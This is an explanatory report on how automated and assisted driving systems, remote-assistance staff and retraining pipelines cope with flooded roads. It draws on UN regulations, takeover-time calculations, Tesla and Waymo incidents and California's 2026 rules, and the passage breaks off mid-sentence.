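United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for cars at up to 130 km/h. It applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Many of the places that flood most often, such as low-water crossings, are therefore outside its scope, but a city motorway like Atlanta's Downtown Connector is the right type of road. (The United States does not apply the regulation.)

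The regulation lists bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point. The system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects such an event. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and any film or game on the car's own displays must stop immediately. The system must escalate the demand within 4 seconds, adding a vibration if the car is still moving.

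If the person does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill. It must not start this until 10 seconds after the demand began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and to stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Until the manoeuvre starts, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the way.

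That exception is important for floods. Elsewhere, the regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and allows full braking when a collision with an obstacle is imminent. It does not specify whether deep water counts as a blocked lane or an obstacle. If a manufacturer treats a flood only as bad weather, it could build a car that keeps driving towards the water while it waits for the person to respond, whereas a car designed to treat the flooded lane as blocked would brake immediately while alerting the person.

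The driver gets an earlier takeover demand for a flood that the system knows about beforehand. For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there even if the driver never responds. A road closure already on the car's map when the trip begins would fit this definition. One that appears during the trip fits less clearly, although it would be sensible to handle it the same way.

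After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches off and the car cannot move again without manual input. Nobody can reactivate the system until the car has been restarted, so if the water is rising, the driver has to drive the car out or leave it.

The United Nations' vehicle forum has since adopted broader rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. These include a new Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, describes a similar division of work, in which a system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over, and must otherwise bring the car to a safe state itself.

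### The time budget

At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), a car that recognises water 80 m ahead will reach it in 3 seconds. During a 10-second transition demand, the car would travel 268 m. Assuming recognition at 80 m is also optimistic, since the public detectors tested on flooded Australian roads often missed distant water.

Three seconds overstates the time available, because the person has to stop the car before the water and not just react before reaching it. For water at distance d, a speed v and a braking rate a, the time left to respond is:

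t = (d − v² / (2a)) / v

At 60 mph, braking at 5 m/s² takes 72 m of the 80 m, which leaves the person 0.3 seconds to react. The table compares three speeds. Its last column shows the distance a Level 3 car needs if it gives a full 10-second takeover demand at constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Time until the car reaches water 80 m away | Time to respond and still stop | Distance for a 10 s demand plus braking |
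| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 7.1 s | 6.0 s | 128 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 4.5 s | 2.7 s | 219 m |
| 60 mph (26.8 m/s) | 3.0 s | 0.3 s | 358 m |

At 25 mph, most people in the experiments would have responded in time. At 40 mph, the time available equals the average takeover time, so a large share of drivers would be too late. At 60 mph, a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds starts braking about 8 m before the water and enters it at about 57 mph.

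The car could slow down much more by braking on its own. If it starts to brake at 5 m/s² half a second after recognising the water, it reaches the edge at about 16 mph and would need another 5 m to stop. When a hazard is this close, waiting for the driver uses up nearly all the distance the car has to slow down.

Gentle braking during the takeover demand is a compromise. A car that slows at 2 m/s² from 60 mph travels 168 m in 10 seconds, instead of 268 m, and slows to 15 mph. That would suit a detector that gives an uncertain warning at 200 m, since the driver gets the full 10 seconds and the car can still stop if they don't respond. Gentle braking doesn't help when the car first recognises the water at 80 m.

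### Why attention fades

The weakness of driver assistance is that people are bad at watching for very rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour.

A driver who supervises a reliable system has a similar task with even rarer signals. Each uneventful trip gives the driver more reason to trust the car. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), a statement from a European road-safety group, uses the term "automation paradox" for the way people become less attentive as the system becomes more capable.

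A better system can lead to more accidents of some kinds if its driver pays less attention. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and its driver, who knows this, misses 1 mistake in 100. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver relaxes and misses 1 mistake in 5, one goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, which is twice as often. These figures are invented, and a less attentive driver could still be safer overall if the system improved enough. But the system may not have improved at all in floods, while the driver has relaxed because it handles everything else well.

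Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes, until the car approached an object that it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

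The same expectation would be dangerous at a flooded dip. A driver may see the water but wait for the car to slow down, and by the time it is clear that the car won't, there is no longer enough room to stop.

### The rules for driver assistance

The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains the original rules for driver assistance. They recognise that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely as it gets better, and require cars to monitor both hands and eyes. If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond within the following limits:

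| Time since the driver looked away | Latest point for the car to | Distance covered at 60 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 134 m |
| 8 s | Escalate the request with a sound or vibration | 214 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 348 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 482 m |

The limits on taking hands off the wheel are looser. The car must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must escalate the prompt within another 10 seconds and begin to stop within 10 seconds after that. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the car must not let them switch the system back on during that trip.

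These limits deal with prolonged inattention and are too slow for a hazard that the car hasn't recognised. If a driver glances at a phone just as water comes into view 80 m ahead, the car reaches the water 2 seconds before the first warning is due.

The regulation also requires the system to try to detect when it is outside its limits, and to inform the driver when it is approaching one. A manufacturer may declare a limit that the car cannot detect if the manufacturer can justify why this is safe. Flooded roads could easily be such a limit. For a system that depends on driver supervision, the manufacturer would presumably argue that the driver will notice the water.

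Amendments that took effect on 26 September 2025 loosen some of these restrictions (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), they let systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip hands-on requests. A further set went forward for a vote in June 2026. In the discussions, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway's representative worried that the extensions might make driver assistance too similar to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair answered that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This doesn't answer China's question, and the committee's chair said the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations.

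### What driver monitoring can detect

A car can detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether their seat belt is fastened, where they are looking, how their head is positioned and whether their eyes are closed. These signals are enough to identify a driver who has fallen asleep, moved out of the seat or spent ten seconds looking at a phone. The car can't detect whether the driver has understood that the road ahead is flooded. Regulation 171 states that current systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement" (daydreaming).

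Under Regulation 171, a driver who has looked away can count as visually engaged again after looking back for as little as 0.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time to judge water across the road. The car should require a longer look if the situation calls for it.

At Level 3, the person is allowed to look away from the road, so monitoring checks whether they are available to take over. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, the person counts as available if the car has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If not, the car gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand. Someone engrossed in a film could easily pass this test because they are awake and able to take over, but they would need time to find out what is happening outside.

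During a transition demand, the car may hand over control once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead. Waiting for a sign that the driver has noticed the water, such as braking, would be safer, but the regulation does not require it.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, shows how monitoring data can seem to prove more than it does. It concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. In 513 million North American lane changes, Tesla found that its driver monitoring had issued a warning in the preceding 7 seconds only 2.5% of the time, which it takes as a sign of high attentiveness. But 2.5% is still about 13 million lane changes, and the figure counts only inattention that the monitor detects and that triggers a warning. A daydreaming driver who faces forward counts as attentive.

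Tesla also wants permission for its system to start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state, which Regulation 171 does not allow. It bases its case partly on collision rates, reporting 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The comparison does not control for weather or wet roads, and drivers choose when to use the system. It could be accurate for ordinary driving without showing how the system performs in floods.

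### Two Teslas and open water

Two incidents involving Tesla's system illustrate what a driver can and cannot contribute. The evidence for each is an owner's account and video, without a public investigation, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Mihalascu (2023), in *Watch Tesla Model 3 Dive Into Flood Water While Running On FSD*, describes a car travelling at 60 mph on a highway outside Mono City, California. It passed a yellow "Flooded" sign, but neither the system nor the driver slowed the car. When it reached water flowing across the road, it hydroplaned, its rear wheels lost their grip, and it slid across the oncoming lane into deep water beside the road. More than half of the car was submerged. The driver was unhurt, and there was no oncoming traffic.

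The owner complained that the car had not slowed down enough for the water. The system should have responded to the sign, but so should the driver, who was responsible for the driving and had time to act. Even if the sign stood only 150 m before the water, a driver who began braking within 2.9 seconds of passing it could have stopped in time by decelerating at 5 m/s². Slowing down without stopping might also have prevented the hydroplaning. Mihalascu suggests that the driver either trusted the system too much or was curious to see what it would do. Gaze tracking would not have helped in either case, because a driver can look at a sign and still leave the decision to the car.

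The other incident took place in February 2026. Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' tried to drive owner into a lake* reports that Daniel Milligan posted a video with the words "My Tesla tried to drive me into a lake today!" The car was running a software version that Tesla began distributing in late January. The word "tried" implies that the car did not reach the lake, presumably because Milligan intervened.

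A lake is easier to avoid than a flood in one respect, because it is always on the map. The software's apparent failure to avoid one suggests that its difficulty with water is not limited to rare weather. The decision to take over was also easier at the lake. Cars obviously can't cross lakes, so Milligan only had to notice where the car was going. The driver near Mono City had to decide that water on an open highway, which other cars may have been crossing, was too dangerous at that speed.

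### When a takeover can work

Takeover is most useful when the warning comes from a flash flood alert, a closure on the map or a roadside sign. These can give the driver minutes, instead of the seconds left once the car sees the water. A car that receives an alert could ask the driver to take over before a low-lying stretch, or it could leave the motorway while the exits are still dry. This would have worked poorly on Atlanta's Connector in May 2026, because the official warning came too late.

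Takeover by the driver can also work on slow streets. At 25 mph the driver has about 6 seconds if the car recognises the water at 80 m or the driver is watching.

On a fast road, the car should stop first and then involve the person. Once the car has stopped on dry road, the person can take half a minute to look at the water, turn round or reverse. This uses human judgement better than an emergency takeover does, because people are slow to react but good at noticing things such as a stranded car or a neighbour waving them back.

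Stopping first also limits the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example of a flood detector on an ordinary wet day, there were about 21 false alarms for every correct one. If each alarm triggered an urgent transition demand, drivers would soon learn to take the wheel and drive on, and would probably do the same at a real flood.

The driver may make the wrong choice even with plenty of time. Many drivers enter floodwater knowingly, and someone who is nearly home may take over to drive through it. Regulation 171 lets the driver override the system with the accelerator, so a car that correctly slows for a flood can still be driven into it. Manufacturers could show the driver an estimated depth, or require a second confirmation before the car moves forward. But a driver who has switched the system off can still drive into the water, as in an ordinary car.

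## Help from remote staff and people sent to the car

When a robotaxi can't determine how to proceed at a flooded road, it normally sends a request for help to staff in an operations centre first. If they can't get it moving, someone has to go and fetch it.

The best public evidence on remote staff comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, after he asked how their remote operations worked. Most describe their remote staff as advisers who never drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares its remote staff to dispatchers who pass information to human lorry drivers.

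### A remote assistance request, step by step

The details differ by company, but a request goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something it can't interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. A Waymo may also ask for a second opinion when it could confidently go on by itself.
2. The car keeps driving, slows down or stops while it waits. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly by this point.
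3. Software passes the request to a free member of staff who has the right training.
4. That person looks at the scene. Zoox's staff have access to what the car sees and hears, and to what it intends to do next.
5. They answer. They might confirm that a road is closed, approve the car's plan or suggest a different path.
6. The car checks the answer against its surroundings, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

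In its letter, Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The company also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. The requests that reach a person are therefore probably harder than average. A flooded road would often be among them, because the situation doesn't become any clearer while the car waits.

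Waymo says its remote staff answer a car in "a matter of seconds" on average. At 40 mph, a car covers about 90 m in five seconds, which is more than the 62 m it needs for a gentle stop. Remote staff therefore can't keep a moving car out of water it has only just detected, but they can help once the car has stopped.

Remote help also depends on the car requesting it. Waymo's staff do not monitor the cars for trouble, so nothing would prompt a car to request help if it detected water but wrongly classified it as crossable, as may have happened in San Antonio.

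### Remote driving and the data link

In remote driving, the car sends video to an operator, who responds with a steering or braking command. The car keeps moving during this exchange, so a delay that would hardly matter if the operator were only giving advice can cause a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 5.4 m at 40 mph and 1.3 m at 10 mph.

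Remote driving also needs an unbroken stream of clear video. A car that sends video from six cameras at 3 megabits per second each uploads 18 megabits per second, and many cars may do this in the same few streets. When the mobile network is busy, or a storm has knocked out a mast, the video has to be coarser or arrive later. Coarse video is a particular problem at a flood, because heavy compression tends to remove faint detail such as ripples and the line of a submerged kerb. Remote assistance, however, can work with a few good still images of a stationary car's surroundings.

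Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows its remote staff to drive the car, and they do so only as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car enforces a 10 mph limit. They can also move it a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla allows this so that a badly placed car can be moved out of the way without waiting for someone to arrive, which would help if water were rising around it.

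Waymo has a much narrower tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a car stopped on a high-speed road to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the hard shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. A car at the edge of a flood would more often need to reverse than to move forward.

The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures they later gave Markey's office. The delays cover sending information one way and don't include the time a person needs to look and decide.

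| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
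| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious risk and criticises Waymo for using staff abroad. Waymo replies that the quality of the network matters more than distance. Its own figures show a longer delay for staff abroad, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that has stopped and is waiting for advice. The time until a person is free to answer can matter far more, because floodwater can rise quickly. On Atlanta's Downtown Connector in May, it rose within two minutes.

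### Staff numbers and queues

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per person. Around half of the staff were in the Philippines, but the team that deals with collisions, police and towing was entirely in the United States.

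Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies declined to tell Markey. The number of staff needed to keep up is:

staff needed = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose cars in fair weather make 1,200 requests an hour and each takes one minute. Those requests occupy 20 of the 70 remote staff and leave 50 free. Then a storm hits a city with 800 cars on the road. If each car needs help three times an hour and each request takes two minutes, the storm adds enough work for 2,400 × 2 ÷ 60 = 80 people.

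The 50 free staff can answer only 1,500 requests an hour, so a queue forms. It stops growing at about 300 cars, because a waiting car makes no new requests. By then, each car drives for 18 minutes, waits for 12 and spends 2 getting its answer. The table shows what happens under other conditions, still with 50 free staff.

| Cars in the storm | Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Staff needed | Cars waiting | Average wait |
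| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 300 | 12 min |
| 800 | 3 | 4 | 160 | 550 | 44 min |
| 800 | 3 | 1 | 40 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 400 | 3 | 2 | 40 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 400 | 6 | 2 | 80 | 150 | 6 min |

The inputs are guesses, but the results show how quickly a service can go from almost no waiting to a long queue. Doubling the time per request, which is plausible if staff must assess muddy water instead of a traffic cone, nearly quadruples the wait. Halving the fleet solves the problem only if the remaining cars don't need help more often. In the last row they need it twice as often, so staff have as much work as before, although fewer cars are blocking the streets.

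An operator can respond to a rise in requests by adding staff or taking cars out of service. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if their workload is too high. Waymo has described a system for adding staff when it expects more requests, which works for a forecast storm but is harder in a sudden emergency.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood still while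 they waited.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts, including a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA (2026)), reported this figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But Waymo told the news site The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average.

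The safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, though the software also contributed by sending so many queries at once. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives would not say how many people it had added.

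Having cars ask remote staff fewer questions was a good solution for dark traffic lights, because a car can watch for cross traffic itself. Cars can't reliably measure the depth of floodwater, so it would be dangerous to have them cross it more decisively. A safer way to reduce requests is to have the car turn round without asking whenever it has room.

### The San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026

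Eleven months later, a line of heavy storms crossed the Bay Area during the morning rush hour. Waymo had tracked the weather for hours and already scaled back its service, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

The car that blocked a passable lane in front of spouting manholes on Oak Street at about 10:20 am was one of those still running. Barmann mentions reports of several stalled Waymos on the same street that morning. Another Waymo was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

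Shortly after 11 am, Waymo notified riders in its app that it had paused service because of the weather. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and was still in effect at 3 pm.

The car on Oak Street did better than the one in San Antonio in that it stopped before the worst of the water. It then needed a way out, which remote assistance is meant to provide. A remote worker could have seen through the car's cameras that other traffic needed the lane and approved a short move to the side or back.

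It is unclear whether the car asked for help, how long it waited or whether anyone answered. It may have been held up by a long queue. The passenger who couldn't get through to Waymo's support line that morning guessed that too many people were calling. But riders' calls and cars' requests may go to different staff, so this is weak evidence that the cars were waiting too. The Oak Street car may also have rejected every path on offer because each led through water.

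Scaling back the fleet was not enough in this storm. It is unclear how far Waymo had reduced it, but the remaining cars still met more flooding than they could handle. Waymo paused the service about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car had become a problem, which stopped new trips but did not help cars that were already stuck. For the Thanksgiving storms, Waymo paused the service in advance, from 4 am on 23 November, according to ABC News.

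### What a remote worker can tell about the water

A remote worker sees the flood through the same cameras as the car's software, so neither can tell how deep muddy water is. The speed of a current is hard to judge from the roadside and harder on a screen, and the worker may never have seen the street dry.

People are better than the car's software at using indirect evidence of the water's depth, such as a person wading up to the knees, and remote staff can also look up a flood gauge or call a colleague. This helps most when the evidence points to danger. A remote worker who sees a half-submerged car can confidently tell the robotaxi to turn round, but has little reason to be confident that an empty stretch of brown water is shallow.

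The running example shows roughly how accurate remote staff would need to be to approve crossings. On an ordinary wet day, 4.5% of the detector's alarms are correct, and the car should stop if the chance of untraversable water is above 1%. Suppose that staff approve 90% of the harmless patches. To bring the risk in approved crossings below 1%, they must approve fewer than about 1 in 5 of the untraversable patches, which seems achievable. In a flash flood, when 71% of alarms are correct, they must approve fewer than about 1 in 280, which few people could do from video. An operator could therefore reasonably let staff approve crossings in ordinary rain, but let them approve only waiting or retreating during a flash flood warning.

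Remote staff also make mistakes in easier cases. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The office cites the case in questioning the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice.

That assurance is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A car can reject a path because it detects a cyclist there, even if the remote worker advised taking it. But if the car asks for help because it can't determine how deep the water is, it has no independent way to check the answer. A second remote worker could check the first, but that would roughly double the staff time per request when staff are already scarce.

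A worker who handles many false alarms may also come to expect that the water is harmless, which would be dangerous in a storm. Waymo retrains its staff every six months and uses recordings of real events in its training, so it could include floods that were deeper than they looked.

### Sending someone to the car

If remote help fails, a person has to move the car. This usually involves the following steps:

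1. Someone reports the problem. It may be the car itself, remote staff, or a police officer or firefighter who calls the company's emergency line.
2. Remote staff try to move the car or get it to move itself.
3. If that fails, the company sends a roadside crew or a tow truck.
4. Whoever reaches the car switches it to manual control and drives it away, or has it towed.

Police and firefighters may move the car themselves if it is in their way. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. They can drive a car that has a steering wheel and pedals, but not Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi, which has neither.

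The best public figures on how well this works come from the power cut. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved and two that emergency workers had moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. Either figure is about 4% of the nearly 1,600 long stops, so most cars eventually moved without a visit.

The remaining few caused serious trouble. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes on Waymo's line for emergency workers. The fire department also told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even when firefighters reach them by phone.

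Waymo would not say at the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, so there is no reliable average retrieval time. If, for example, a crew needed 45 minutes per car, including the drive, ten crews would take more than four and a half hours to retrieve 62 cars. The actual disruption to Waymo's service lasted overnight and into the next day.

A flood would make most of these steps slower. The water that stopped the robotaxi may also block the tow truck, and a crew can't safely wade to a car in a current. Crews also have to be careful with an electric car that has taken in water. Focal News reported that fire officials in San Francisco were warning owners that same week about fires in electric vehicles after saltwater flooding. In San Antonio, it took until Friday to recover the car that entered the water on Monday.

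Waiting can make the car harder to retrieve. If the water rises 10 cm in half an hour, a car that stopped in shallow water may be close to floating by the time a crew arrives. An operator should send crews first to cars on low ground near rising water, even if a car elsewhere has been waiting longer. After the power cut, Waymo told the city it had set up a triage system for operational problems, which could include such a rule.

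### Rules on remote staff and access for emergency workers

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some of them implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law passed after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the law requires companies to run a dedicated emergency phone line, gives remote staff the ability to immobilise a car, and lets emergency officials move a car or direct it to move.

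Companies have to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The dispatcher in December 2025 waited more than 50 minutes. Even after the company answers, the caller still has to wait for remote staff or a crew to move the car.

Remote staff must also meet licensing and training standards, and emergency workers must have access to the car's manual override, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The legal news site Inside Global Tech reports that companies must also give emergency services a plan that covers how to remove a car from the road.

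Local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This could quickly clear low streets before they flood, if officials act early enough. A car already stuck in traffic or facing water can't comply. The order might also lead to more requests for help, as many cars try to leave at the same time.

The rules also require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, at the scene or remotely. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for 12 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives on, would not count. During the power cut, the reports would have covered roughly 64 of the nearly 1,600 long stops. To find out whether remote assistance can cope with a storm, regulators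 would also need the number of requests and how long cars waited.

State Senator Dave Cortese has proposed going further with SB 1246, which would set ratios of remote staff to cars (NBC Palm Springs (2026)). A ratio is easy to check but hard to set, because the number of staff needed depends on conditions. In the queue example, one person is enough for 150 cars in fair weather, but the storm requires one for every 10. A ratio based on the storm would leave most of the staff idle on ordinary days, while one based on fair weather would leave too few staff for the storm. A more useful rule would require a company to show that it can keep waits short when a large share of its cars in one city need help at the same time, or to take cars off the road if it can't.

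The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. Limits on connection delay make most sense for remote driving, while for remote assistance it matters more how long a car waits for an answer.

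The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping is of little use here because it assumes a driver is in the seat. The UN's broader rules of 2026 do not let a system rely on a person who isn't ready. If regulators apply that principle to remote staff, a robotaxi at the edge of a flood would need a safe fallback when nobody answers, and stopping in the last passable lane would be a poor choice.

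## How rare cases are found, labelled and added to training data

Every takeover, request for remote help and stranded car can leave a recording that engineers use to retrain the driving system. A single recording of a flood has almost no effect on a large network, so engineers search for similar scenes and give them more weight in training.

### From one failure to a retrained model

Suppose a car detects water on a fast road, slows down and drives in. The repair goes roughly like this:

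1. The car saves a log. The production cars that Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving While Deployed* record 60 seconds around each takeover, half before and half after, including the sensor data and the paths the software had planned.
2. Engineers replay the log to find out whether sensing, prediction or planning failed.
3. They search the fleet's stored recordings for similar scenes.
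4. People or software label those scenes with what was there and what the car should have done.
5. Engineers change the training mix so that the new scenes come up more often.
6. They retrain all or part of the network, test it and send it to the cars.

The second step determines what data to collect. If the network classified the water as dry road, it needs more labelled pictures of water. If it predicted that a car stalled in the flood would keep moving, the failure was in prediction. But if it detected the water and the planner drove on anyway, as Waymo's account of San Antonio suggests, more pictures of water would help little. The planner needs examples in which the right response to detected water is to stop.

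Ideally, engineers would repeat these steps continuously. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers still mostly treat such feedback as a fixed dataset for one round of retraining. A single round leaves the retrained system's new mistakes uncorrected.

### Searching the fleet's recordings

One car can generate terabytes of data an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a study of how to search driving logs. That is too much for people to watch or for the cars to upload in full.

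An onboard trigger is a rule that makes the car save a clip when something specific happens, such as hard braking or a slipping wheel. It works immediately but catches only events its author anticipated. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, one trigger fires when the car would hit something within a second at its current speed. Floodwater would not set it off unless the software treated water as an obstacle. A flood trigger could instead combine heavy rain with a hole in the lidar data, but many harmless puddles would set it off too.

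Engineers can also run several networks on the same clip and save it if their estimates differ. If five networks put the chance of water at 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 32 percentage points, which suggests that more training examples would help. If all five give 50%, the picture may be ambiguous. The method fails when all five give 2% for a real flood, which can easily happen if they were all trained on the same dry roads. Comparing one network's estimates a few seconds apart may work better. If it classifies a patch of road as asphalt from 60 m and as water from 10 m, the earlier image is a useful example of distant water, and the later estimate provides a provisional label for it.

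Engineers long searched stored video with structured queries and hand-written rules, but newer systems accept ordinary language. One common design converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its description have similar lists. An engineer can then rank millions of clips by how closely they match "flooded underpass" or a frame from the original failure.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of rare scenes that Waymo's engineers built by combining rules with a language model. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to its logs, and the language model, Google's Gemini, searched for unusual objects. In one test, the two methods together reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888. People then kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original total. "Flooded road" is one of the search criteria, in a category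 that also covers animals, debris and roadside fires.

Other systems score clips for rarity. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions and give each element e a score:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n + α))

N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that limits the score of extremely rare elements. If 20 of 200,000 images contain floodwater, floodwater scores about 9.2 (ignoring α), while cars, which appear in 150,000, score 0.3. An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, adjusted so that a long list of common objects doesn't make the image look rare. Mao and colleagues took about 2,500 of the highest-scoring images and kept 1,000 after checking them by hand. Rare scenes are not necessarily dangerous, and the paper's rare terms include "geese" and "ship".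 A flood described as a "wet road" would score too low.

*nuReasoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring danger. Its software examines 30-second clips at one frame per second and rates them from 1 to 10, with "surface hazards" among the scene types. A clip scores high only if the unusual element clearly changes the car's behavior, for example by making it brake or wait. This filter would probably keep the San Antonio flood, because the car slowed down. It could reject a flood like the one in Atlanta, which Rachael Knudsen's robotaxi entered at normal speed, even though failing to slow down is the more complete failure.

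### Labelling what the car should have done

Labelling the right action is more complicated than labelling water in a picture, which means outlining it. Xu and colleagues describe a process in which a person finds the moment when the critical event becomes visible, and an existing model generates up to 64 paths the car could take from there. Software reduces these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12, and the person picks three and scores them.

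Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A path that leads smoothly into deep water could lose 2 points for safety and score 8, the same as a needless stop that loses 1 point for braking and 1 for inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, but the basic scale is far from the earlier example, in which entering deep water was 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The scale matters because at least one research team has used the score as a training reward.

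Raters are also limited to the generated paths, so they cannot choose the right one if none stops before the water or reverses out of it. They see the flood through the car's cameras, so unless someone measured the depth, their label will depend on a guess about it.

A small number of labels has a modest effect, even when the labels are good. Training a baseline model on the dataset's 2,037 training clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Giving the model views from several cameras added another 0.08 points.

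### One flood in a million clips

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how far the output for a clip is from the label:

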